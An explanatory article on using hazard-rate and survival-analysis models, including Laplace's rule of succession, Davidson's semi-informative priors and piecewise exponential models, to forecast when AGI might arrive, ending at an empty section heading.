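# Piecewise hazard and survival models of when transformative AI will arrive

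## What is a hazard rate, and how can it describe the arrival of AGI?

A hazard model of AI progress forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI, roughly, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can, at no greater cost. The forecaster assigns AGI some chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. This chance is the hazard rate, and the forecaster uses it to calculate how likely AGI is by 2030, 2040 or 2100. The simplest models use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating a chance from a track record, and they assume one unknown rate that never changes. Piecewise models let the rate jump when the conditions of research change, as they arguably did when deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) took over the field in the 2010s. Both kinds of model can start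 from the fact that some seventy years of AI research have not produced AGI, on most definitions of it, and still give likely dates that are decades apart.

The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Medical researchers use it to study the time from diagnosis to death, but the methods also apply to other events. Rodríguez's *Survival Models* mentions age at marriage and how long people stay in a job. In *Variational Bayes survival analysis for unemployment modelling*, Boškoski, Perne and colleagues (2021) used the same tools to estimate how long job seekers in Slovenia would take to find work. "Survival" just means that the event has not happened yet, so a year without AGI counts as a year survived, whether or not AGI would be a good thing.

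### From a rate to a probability

Let T be the time at which the event happens, in years from some starting point. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened before. To get it exactly, take the chance that the event falls in a short interval after t, divide by the length of the interval, and let the interval shrink towards zero:

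h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0

The condition after the bar matters a lot. AGI might be unlikely to arrive in 2050 because it will probably have come earlier, but the hazard in 2050 could still be quite high, since it is conditional on AGI not having arrived before then.

*Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) gives the step that connects the two functions. The chance of getting through one short interval without the event is about 1 − h(t)Δt. Getting through a long period means getting through every short interval in it, so these chances multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product becomes an exponential:

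S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up from time 0 to time t, which Rodríguez suggests thinking of as the sum of the risks faced over that period. Only this sum affects the survival probability at the end, so three years at a rate of 0.10 and six years at 0.05 both give a survival probability of 74%. The hazard rate can also be calculated from the survival curve, as minus the slope of log S(t). A forecaster who publishes a smooth curve of the probability of AGI by each date therefore implicitly commits to a hazard rate for every year it covers.

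For any period from a to b, the conversion is:

P(event between a and b, given none by a) = 1 − exp(−[H(b) − H(a)])

Suppose the hazard of AGI is a constant 5% a year, a rate of 0.05, from the start of 2027.

| By the end of | Years elapsed | Cumulative hazard | Chance of no AGI yet | Chance that AGI arrived since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | 0.15 | 86% | 14% |
| 2039 | 13 | 0.65 | 52% | 34% |
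| 2100 | 74 | 3.70 | 2.5% | 50% |

The last column shows the chances as seen from the start of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030, the chance that it arrives in the 2030s rises from 34% to 39%, because an earlier arrival has been ruled out. The median arrival date is late 2040. The mean wait, which for a constant rate is one divided by the rate, is 20 years. Although the hazard never changes, the chance of arrival in a given year, as seen from 2027, falls from 4.9% for 2027 to 1.5% for 2050.

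Downey's *Hazard and Survival* works through the same compounding for a question from an internet forum. Someone with a tumour that had a 2% yearly chance of turning malignant asked whether the chance over five years was 10%. If the 2% is constant and the same for everyone, the five-year chance is 9.6%, and the chance that the tumour has still not turned malignant after ten years is about 82%. Downey multiplies the yearly chances of staying clear (0.98 × 0.98 and so on) instead of using the exponential. Epoch AI, a research group, does the same for AGI forecasts, calculating the chance of arrival as one minus the product of the yearly chances of non-arrival. At low rates the two methods give similar results. Multiplying thirteen yearly factors of 0.95 gives a 51% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2039, compared with 52% in the table.

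The difference between a hazard rate and a probability matters a great deal at high rates. A constant hazard of 0.9 a year gives a 59% chance of arrival within the year (1 − exp(−0.9)), not 90%. Stanford's *Survival analysis* course notes state that a hazard rate can take any non-negative value. The same hazard can therefore be written as 0.075 a month or 9 a decade, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

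Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, interpret the cumulative hazard as the number of events to expect if the event could repeat. If AGI could arrive repeatedly, at an average of 0.9 arrivals a year, about 41 years in a hundred would have no arrival, 37 would have exactly one, and the rest would have two or more. Because some years would have several arrivals, only 59 in a hundred would have any. A 90% chance of arrival within a year needs a rate of about 2.3.

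Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, warn that the formula always gives wrong results when there are competing risks, meaning other events that could happen first and move the subject into a different state. Their examples are medical, but AGI has possible competing risks too, such as a war or a permanent ban that ends AI research. If such an event had a constant hazard of 1% a year alongside the 5% for AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2100 would be 82%, not the 97.5% that the table implies.

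### One event that has not happened

In most survival data, some of the events have not happened by the time the study ends. In a lung-cancer trial described by Clark and colleagues, 124 of 164 patients relapsed. For the other 40, the researchers knew only that any relapse would have come after the last follow-up. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Leaving these patients out would bias the results, because the patients who go longest without relapsing are the most likely to have no relapse date. The standard remedy is to use what is known about each patient. Someone who relapsed at time t contributes the probability of relapsing at that time, and someone who had not relapsed by time t contributes S(t).

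The historical record on AGI is a single right-censored observation, meaning that AGI has not arrived yet. The only evidence it gives about a hazard rate is the probability that such a rate would have left the world without AGI until now. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), starts counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually treated as the start of the field. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year since then gives a 93% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026. A hazard of 1% gives about 50%, and 5% gives 3%.

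A record without AGI is always more probable under a lower hazard rate, and most probable under a rate of zero, so a forecaster needs evidence or assumptions from outside the record to justify any positive rate. Anyone who finds 5% a year plausible from 2027 onwards must either accept that the past seventy years without AGI were a 3-in-100 outcome or hold that the rate used to be lower. Piecewise models make the second view precise.

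A hazard rate is also an odd thing to assign to AGI, because it can't be estimated by counting cases. Doctors can find that a disease has a hazard of 2% a year by following many patients, but there is no set of similar worlds in which to count arrivals of AGI. Davidson describes the probabilities in the report as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and a companion post from Open Philanthropy acknowledges that AGI has no clear historical analogies and that other people's judgement calls would have led to somewhat different numbers. A hazard of 5% a year expresses how strongly someone expects AGI in the coming year if it hasn't arrived by the start of that year. The date AGI actually arrives would do little to refute that number. AGI in 2027 would be a mild surprise, and so would no AGI by 2060 (an 18% chance), but neither would show that 5% was unreasonable.

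A hazard that expresses a belief can also change while the underlying risk stays the same. Downey modifies the tumour example so that half of patients have a constant 1% yearly risk and half have 3%, and nobody knows who is in which half. The hazard to state for the first year is 2%. If the tumour stays benign that year, the patient is slightly more likely to belong to the low-risk half, so the stated hazard drops to 1.99%, then to 1.98% after another benign year. AGI forecasters face the same situation with far more uncertainty about the underlying rate. The hazard they should state is the predictive hazard, which averages over the possible true rates, and it falls with every uneventful year unless something else raises it.

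### What counts as arrival

This arithmetic is meaningful only once the event is defined. Clark and colleagues advise medical researchers to choose an end-point that nobody can misclassify. Death from any cause is a good one, while death from a particular disease is less robust because somebody has to decide what the patient died of. AGI is a very poor end-point by that standard, because somebody has to decide whether a system qualifies.

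Davidson defines AGI by ability and price. On almost every cognitive task, a program or set of programs must match any human, and it must not cost more than a person doing the same work. A collection of narrower systems working together would count. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), instead defines transformative AI by its effects on the world. Ord's examples of the threshold are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people do not share), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord deliberately keeps the definition loose, and chooses this point because people would want their plans to have produced results by then.

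Either event could easily come first. Programs that meet Davidson's definition might take years to spread through firms and laboratories before they changed much. Alternatively, AI that was still very bad at some ordinary human tasks might double the pace of research. A 5% hazard for Davidson's AGI is therefore no reason to assign 5% to Ord's transformative AI. Many published forecasts concern neither event. For example, some that Ord collects are about AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs.

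In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a Comment in *Nature* that AGI is already here. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and real competence within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike mind, because no person is perfect or masters everything, and the human brain is only one way to build an intelligence. They grade the evidence in three ascending tiers, as one might for a person: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best large language models had already met the first two tiers, and that this is enough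 to count as general intelligence.

If they are right that their event has already happened, a hazard model of it has nothing left to forecast. Its date would be left-censored, meaning that it is known only to lie before a certain time (*survivalGPU*, 2026). But Davidson's event is different. In *Nature*, they compare AI with an individual human and regard cost as irrelevant. Davidson's wording, read strictly, compares AI with whichever human is good at the task, a standard no single person meets, and adds a condition on cost. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, complains that they treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. For forecasting, at least, that complaint seems right. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), looks at a scale with several grades of AGI, whose 2025 update rated AI as "emerging" but not yet "competent". So much the same systems could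 count as AGI, a weak form of it, or something short of it, even among people who agree about what those systems can do.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that a better definition of AGI would help. They suggest that if AGI were a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when someone has built it. In their view, there is no capability threshold at which AI's properties or impacts change suddenly, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Their objection challenges a basic requirement of hazard models, which need an event with a date.

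Ord accepts that the concept of AGI is vague but denies that this makes it useless. Ord compares it to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. They cannot name the moment they enter it, because the haze thickens gradually, but it was still sensible to plan for the cloud from the valley and to rope themselves together on the way up. The concept is least useful at the edge of the cloud, and Ord thinks that AI may be there now, though Ord would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* article does. Toner (2026) recommends dropping the term and naming the particular milestone that is supposed to change things, such as fully automated AI research and development. That would suit a hazard model well, but the model would answer a narrower question.

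The vagueness does less harm to longer-range forecasts. Suppose reasonable people could disagree about the date of arrival by a year in either direction. With a constant annual hazard of 5% from the start of 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 is 48%, and shifting the date by a year changes it only to 45% or 50%. The chance by the end of 2029 is 14%, and the same shift changes it to under 10% or to 18%.

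## What does Laplace's rule assume, and what did it predict for AGI?

Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to estimate a hazard rate from seventy years without AGI, and it works even when the event has never happened. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen and put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that the many writers who have ridiculed this calculation often quote it out of context. The calculation was for someone who knew only the record of past sunrises, and Laplace went on to add that the odds were incomparably higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

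### From a track record to a probability

The rule treats the past as a series of trials that each succeed or fail. Every trial has the same chance of success, p, whatever happened in the others. p is unknown, and the rule assumes that before the first trial all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so p is as likely to lie between 0.50 and 0.51 as between 0 and 0.01. Statisticians call this a uniform prior (a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence).

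For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, each value of p therefore deserves a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights:

P(success on the next trial | n failures) = ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The top integral is 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] and the bottom one is 1/(n + 1). If s of the n trials had succeeded, the same method would give (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding two imaginary, or "virtual", trials to the observed ones, one a success and the other a failure. Without the virtual success, the estimated probability of an event that had never happened would be zero.

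Davidson applied the rule to AGI by treating each calendar year since 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so AGI had a 1 in 66 chance (1.5%) of arriving in 2021. Each later year's chance of failure has to take account of the failures before it, so the chance of sixteen more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. That left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and the same shortcut gives 55% by the end of 2100. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the rule now gives 1 in 72 for 2027, 12% by the end of 2036 and 51% by the end of 2100.

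According to Zabell, the statistician R. A. Fisher observed that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so applying it can go wrong only where the case doesn't fit them. One assumption that fits AGI badly is that every year is an equal trial, which implies that AI researchers had the same chance of building AGI in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic, and piecewise models are meant to relax it. The uniform prior would also cause problems, even if the yearly chance had been constant.

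### A constant rate and a falling forecast

The rule gives AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving in the first year, 1/12 after ten years without AGI and 1/72 after seventy. As in Downey's tumour example, the model assumes that the underlying hazard is constant, and only the estimate of it falls.

Under the uniform prior, the chance that p is above 10% is 90% before any trials and about 0.1% after 64 failures, since a yearly chance above 10% would almost certainly have produced AGI already. Lower values are much harder to rule out, so the chance that p is above 1% falls only from 99% to 52%.

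Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, makes the same point about survival in general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord shows that it arises even with a constant or rising hazard rate, as long as the size of the hazard is uncertain, although people often think it requires a hazard rate that falls with age.

The calculation also works in continuous time, without dividing history into trials. Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate λ, and a forecaster is unsure how large it is. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this uncertainty. It gives each value of λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), where a and b are positive numbers that the forecaster chooses. The mean is a/b, and for a given mean, a larger a expresses more confidence. For a given λ the survival function is e^(−λt), and averaging this over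 the gamma distribution gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · [b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (b/(b + t))^a

where b^a/Γ(a) is the constant that makes the weights add up to one. The predictive hazard is minus the slope of log S(t):

h(t) = a/(b + t)

The expected hazard rate starts at a/b and falls as t grows, although λ itself never changes. It falls because surviving for t years leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + t. Dorsch gives this updating step in *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper.

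Uncertainty about the rate also makes very late dates much more likely. Take two forecasters who both start with a hazard of 1% a year. The first is certain of that rate, while the second has a gamma distribution over it with a = 1 and b = 100. After a century without AGI, the first forecaster's hazard is still 1%, while the second's has fallen to 0.5%. At the outset, the first gives a 5% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years, and the second gives 25%. The second forecaster's median wait is 100 years, but the tail is so long that the mean wait is infinite.

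### Two faults and a partial repair

Davidson found two serious faults in the rule. The first is that it is wildly optimistic about the early years of research. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first year of research and 91% within ten years, though people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to the uniform one, doesn't help much. It also gives 50% for the first year, and 82% for the first ten.

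After 64 failures, Laplace's rule puts the yearly chance of AGI at 1.5%. Under the rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Davidson argues that there was reason for doubt even before them, because projects of this kind usually take a long time. Correcting the rule's initial optimism therefore lowers the forecast for 2036 as well.

The rule's other fault is that its answer depends on the unit of time. It gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

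The seismologists disagree because they started from different beliefs. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. Before looking at any data, the first seismologist was therefore committed to a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade, and the second to a 1/11 chance. The rule's uniform prior relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Zabell describes similar objections to that principle from George Boole and other nineteenth-century critics, and how easily it produces contradictory probabilities when someone divides up the possibilities differently.

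Sevilla and Erdil repair the rule by cutting time into shorter and shorter trials and taking the limit. If an event has not happened in Y years of observation, then

P(it does not happen in the next t years) = Y/(Y + t)

This is the gamma result with a = 1 and b = Y, and both seismologists now get 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil also considered a prior that stays the same under any change of units, which gives each rate λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. This prior works well if the event has happened at least once, but otherwise it leads to the absurd conclusion that the event will never happen. The repaired rule avoids this because it includes one virtual success, as Laplace's did.

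The repair barely changes the forecast for AGI. At the end of 2020, after 64 years of research, the repaired rule gave a 16/80, or 20%, chance of AGI arriving within 16 years, the same as before. The early optimism gets worse, because a field one month old would have had even odds of producing AGI within another month. Davidson compares this reasoning to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about one more. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Whether 64 years is a short record for AGI depends on how long one should have expected AGI to take.

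The repaired rule is a special case of the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a given time falls as a power of that time. The distribution's hazard is a constant divided by the time elapsed (Cook 2012, *The Lindy effect*). Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for this distribution eight years before Davidson's report. They were forecasting when researchers would be able to see a clear path to AGI, which would happen before AGI itself arrived.

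Their case includes both Laplace's rule applied to an unknown constant hazard and an argument from dimensional analysis. The second argument is roughly that if the only length of time a forecaster knows is how long research has gone on so far, any estimate of the remaining wait must be a multiple of that length. The chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure must then equal the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure.

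Davidson rejects that conclusion for the early years of a field. One year in, researchers already had reason to think AGI would take much longer than another year, because they in effect knew a second length of time, how long ambitious technologies usually take. After a very long run of failures, that knowledge matters less and the Pareto shape becomes reasonable. Davidson also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an argument against using a bell curve for the arrival date. The curve's tail falls so fast that each additional year of failure would eventually make success in the following year more likely, but 500 years of failed effort should not make anyone increasingly confident of success in the 501st.

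### Davidson's more general rule

Davidson keeps the trials and the constant, unknown p, but replaces the uniform prior with one chosen from a wider family, the beta distributions. Choosing a beta prior amounts to choosing how many virtual successes and virtual failures to start with, and the numbers need not be whole. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

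Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success before any failures have been observed, and v is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. The gamma hazard a/(b + t) is the same formula in continuous time, with a = v and b = vN.

A forecast needs two more inputs to determine n. The first is the regime start-time, the date from which failures count as evidence. Most of Davidson's calculations use 1956. The second is the definition of a trial, which could be a year or a fixed percentage increase in research or compute.

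The number of virtual successes controls how fast the estimate falls. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail, the estimate drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable. If the yearly chance is 1%, a run of a hundred failures has a 37% chance of occurring. That is somewhat surprising, so it should noticeably lower the estimate, but it doesn't justify cutting the estimate to a tenth or less. Davidson preferred a value between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range has little effect on near-term forecasts but matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, for example, the chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort is 20% with one virtual success and 33% with half of one.

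The first-trial probability matters far more. The forecasts in the table are made at the end of 2020, using yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance, as seen from 1956, of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20% | 55% |
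| 1/50 | 43% | 0.9% | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7% |

The second column gives a good reason to distrust Laplace's rule here. Someone who was equally confident in Laplace's rule and the 1/300 version in 1956 should have favoured the 1/300 version by more than 50 to 1 by 2020, because it gave a much higher probability to what actually happened.

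The table also shows that past failures have little effect on the lowest forecasts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that decades without AGI can't by themselves justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. To go lower within this framework, a forecaster has to think that AGI looked extremely hard before anyone had tried to build it.

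This approach also stops the forecast from depending on the unit of time, provided the forecaster derives the first-trial probability from the chance of AGI over a fixed period. For example, if that chance is 10% over the first 20 years, monthly trials get a lower first-trial probability than yearly ones.

The drawback is that someone has to choose a number. But Zabell argues that the only satisfactory form of the principle of indifference is that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, which makes the uniform prior a judgement too. Applying the uniform prior to AGI in 1956 was a bad judgement.

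### Where the 1/300 came from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of past or planned achievements. Davidson considered the most informative group to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to develop. The eleven successes Davidson listed took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out fields that failed, the conservative reading was more cautious than the median suggests. It gave AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. An optimistic reading gave a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/50.

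Two of the other comparisons set upper limits on the first-trial probability. The first is based on how rarely developments transform work and society, as AGI might. Davidson assumed that there have been two such developments in history and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gave a limit of 1/130. The second is based on the potentially transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. Giving each of them a high first-trial probability would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. This suggested a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 under stricter assumptions, though Davidson had very little confidence in the exact figures.

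The remaining comparison was with notable mathematical conjectures. It had the best data, which as of 2021 implied that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. But Davidson considered it the least informative of the four comparisons because he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

Davidson describes all of these arguments as fairly weak. Davidson weighed them informally to reach a final range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate, and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. This rough guess is the formula's most important input. In the table, moving from 1/300 to 1/100 roughly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036.

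A forecaster may also count the same evidence twice. The first-trial probability is supposed to reflect what was reasonable to think in 1956, but anyone choosing it in 2021 knew that AGI had not arrived and may have picked a lower number because of that. The 64 failures would then lower the forecast once through N and again through n.

### The forecasts of 2021

With yearly trials, Davidson's central estimate was a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The headline figures averaged several versions of the model, some of which gave higher chances because they measured trials by growth in research or compute. Davidson initially put 10% weight on AGI being impossible, then shifted the weights towards the versions that had given the highest probability to no AGI by 2020.

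| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low case also puts no weight on trials measured in compute and doubles the initial weight on AGI being impossible. The high case combines the larger first-trial probability with faster growth in research inputs and, for the most part, a later regime start-time. Davidson considered both cases quite extreme because each makes several independent choices that push in the same direction. Epoch AI's summary of the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives the central version's probability of AGI as about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050, with a median date beyond 2100. Even the high case put the chance of AGI by 2100 below 50%, whereas Laplace's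 rule had put it at 55%.

Davidson deliberately left most of what people knew about AI in 2021 out of these figures. The question was what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the resources going into AI research and on whether AGI had arrived. Davidson also repeated the central calculation assuming no AGI by 2025, for readers who were confident from the AI systems of the day that AGI was at least five years away. This lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By Davidson's definition of AGI, the assumption turned out to be correct. The lower figure does not reflect how much more capable AI became between 2021 and 2025, because capabilities short of AGI are not an input to the model.

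## How is a forecast built in which the hazard jumps?

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it assume that every trial since 1956 has had the same unknown chance of producing AGI. A piecewise model divides the years into regimes and gives each regime its own rate. A forecaster can then believe that AGI was very unlikely in 1970 and is fairly likely in 2030, without treating the early failures as strong evidence against the later date.

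### The model from medical statistics

The standard tool is the piecewise exponential model, which medical statisticians use when a patient's risk changes over time. It cuts time at one or more change-points and keeps the hazard flat in between. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the rates in successive intervals, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the years spent in each interval by time t, then

S(t) = exp(−[λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + …])

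The sum in brackets is the cumulative hazard, now made up of rates multiplied by lengths of time. *Stable Survival Extrapolation via Transfer Learning* (2024) gives an equivalent description, in which a patient who reaches time t has survived each interval in turn, so the chances of surviving the intervals are multiplied together.

Suppose the hazard of AGI was 0.1% a year from the start of 1956 to the end of 2011, and has been 5% a year since. The cumulative hazard by the end of 2026 is 56 × 0.001 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.806, which gives a 45% chance of no AGI so far. A constant 5% since 1956 gave only 3%. The jump lets a forecaster use 5% for the coming years without implying that AGI's absence so far was very unlikely, but the forecaster has to defend two rates and the date of the jump instead of one rate.

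Statisticians developed much of the theory in the early 1980s. Friedman (1982), in *Piecewise Exponential Models for Survival Data with Covariates*, analysed groups in which each person's hazard is constant within an interval but can differ from other people's. Laird and Olivier, in *Covariance Analysis of Censored Survival Data Using Log-Linear Analysis Techniques* (1981), showed that researchers could fit such models with existing software for tables of counts, and noted that Holford had independently derived much of the theory. This works because the estimate for each interval depends only on how many events occurred and how much time people spent at risk. For example, ten relapses in 200 patient-years give an estimated rate of 0.05 a year.

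In those models the statistician usually picks the dates at which the rate may change. Leukaemia researchers asked instead whether a failure rate had changed at all. In *On Testing for a Constant Hazard Against a Change-Point Alternative*, Matthews and Farewell (1982) developed a test of a constant rate against a rate with a single change-point. Sertkaya and Sözer write the hazard in this model as λ until time τ and ρλ afterwards, so the rate jumps by a factor of ρ. Matthews, Farewell and Pyke (1985) developed another test for the same problem in *Asymptotic Score-Statistic Processes and Tests for Constant Hazard Against a Change-Point Alternative*.

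All of this work relies on observed events. AGI has not yet arrived, so the best-fitting rate is zero in every interval, however the forecaster divides up the years. Using more intervals adds rates to estimate but no data to estimate them from.

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when they judge a drug before most patients have died. Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio (2025), in *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo*, report that since 2018, 56% of the cancer appraisals by England's health-technology assessor have used data in which most deaths were still to come. They argue that when data are so sparse, only an informative prior can give sensible results beyond the end of the study. This argument applies even more strongly to AGI.

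### Building one for AGI

Nobody seems to have published a full piecewise hazard model of AGI's arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents Davidson's framework, which has one unknown rate per trial, as a check on forecasts that rely on the details of AI development. So unless they come from a named author, the AGI figures below are illustrations of the method, not forecasts that anyone has defended.

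To build such a model, a forecaster has to:

1. choose the change-points, or assign a probability to each possible date;
2. put a prior on the rate in each regime;
3. decide how much the old rate says about the new one;
4. update on the fact that AGI has not arrived;
5. average over whatever is still uncertain.

The easiest way to carry out steps 2 and 3 is to give each regime its own gamma prior and to treat the rates as unrelated. Hardcastle and colleagues note that statisticians often choose independent gamma priors because they make the calculation convenient. Take a gamma prior with one virtual success and a mean of 1/N a year for the current regime. After T years of that regime without AGI,

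P(no AGI in the next t years) = (N + T)/(N + T + t)

The formula no longer includes the old regime. Failures in that regime lower the estimate of the old rate, but that rate no longer applies and gives no information about the new one.

Davidson's regime start-time works the same way. The calculation leaves out failures before that time, on the view that they are very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. It is the crudest kind of piecewise model, with one change-point at a known date and no connection between the rates before and after it.

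### What the start-time does to the forecast

Besides 1956, Davidson tries start-times of 2000, 1945, 1650 and 5000 BC. Davidson estimates that around 2000, $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to the human brain's, taken as 10¹⁵ operations a second. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers started trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. The 5000 BC start-time reflects the view that people have been trying to automate their work since society began.

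Davidson gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, with yearly trials and one virtual success:

| Start of the clock | First-trial probability 1/1000 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
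| 1956 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast by about half at 1/50 and leaves it unchanged at 1/1000, where the early failures had barely lowered it.

Davidson's final estimates mix early and late start-times. In the summary, the central case puts 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000, and the high case puts 20% on 1956 and 80% on 2000. In the conclusion's more complicated breakdown, the late 15% of the central case belongs to a version of the model that measures trials in compute. Its regime starts when a training run first uses as much compute as a human brain would in two weeks, which Davidson takes as the minimum needed to develop and debug an AGI. The versions based on calendar years and on researchers keep 1956. When Davidson moved those to 2000 as well, the central chance of AGI by 2036 rose only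 from 7.3% to 7.4%.

The start date matters much more with an uninformative prior. In the same report, Laplace's rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the clock starts in 1800 and 43% if it starts in 2000. Sevilla and Erdil's repaired version of the rule is just as sensitive. It puts the chance of no AGI for another t years at T/(T + t), where T is the number of years since the start date. The next table applies it at the end of 2026, with T counted from the start of 1956, 2000 or 2012 (71, 27 or 15 years). The year 2012 is a common choice for the beginning of the deep-learning boom.

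| Start of the clock | AGI in 2027–2029 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI in 2040–2100 | No AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 4% | 11% | 36% | 49% |
| 2000 | 10% | 23% | 41% | 27% |
| 2012 | 17% | 30% | 37% | 17% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Changing the start date from 1956 to 2012 nearly triples the probability of AGI in the 2030s and cuts the probability that it has not arrived by 2100 by about two-thirds. The calculation uses no information about the deep-learning era except its start date, so a forecaster who chose 2012 only because they started paying attention to AI that year would get the same table.

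The numbers move so much because the rule is extremely optimistic at the start of any regime. With the clock starting in 2012, it gave even odds at the end of that year that AGI would arrive by the end of 2013, and at the end of 2016 that it would arrive by the end of 2021. Davidson found the same fault in Laplace's rule with a 1956 start. The long record of failure since 1956 had removed most of that optimism, but a new start-time brings it back because it discards the earlier failures.

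### Resetting the clock and raising the rate

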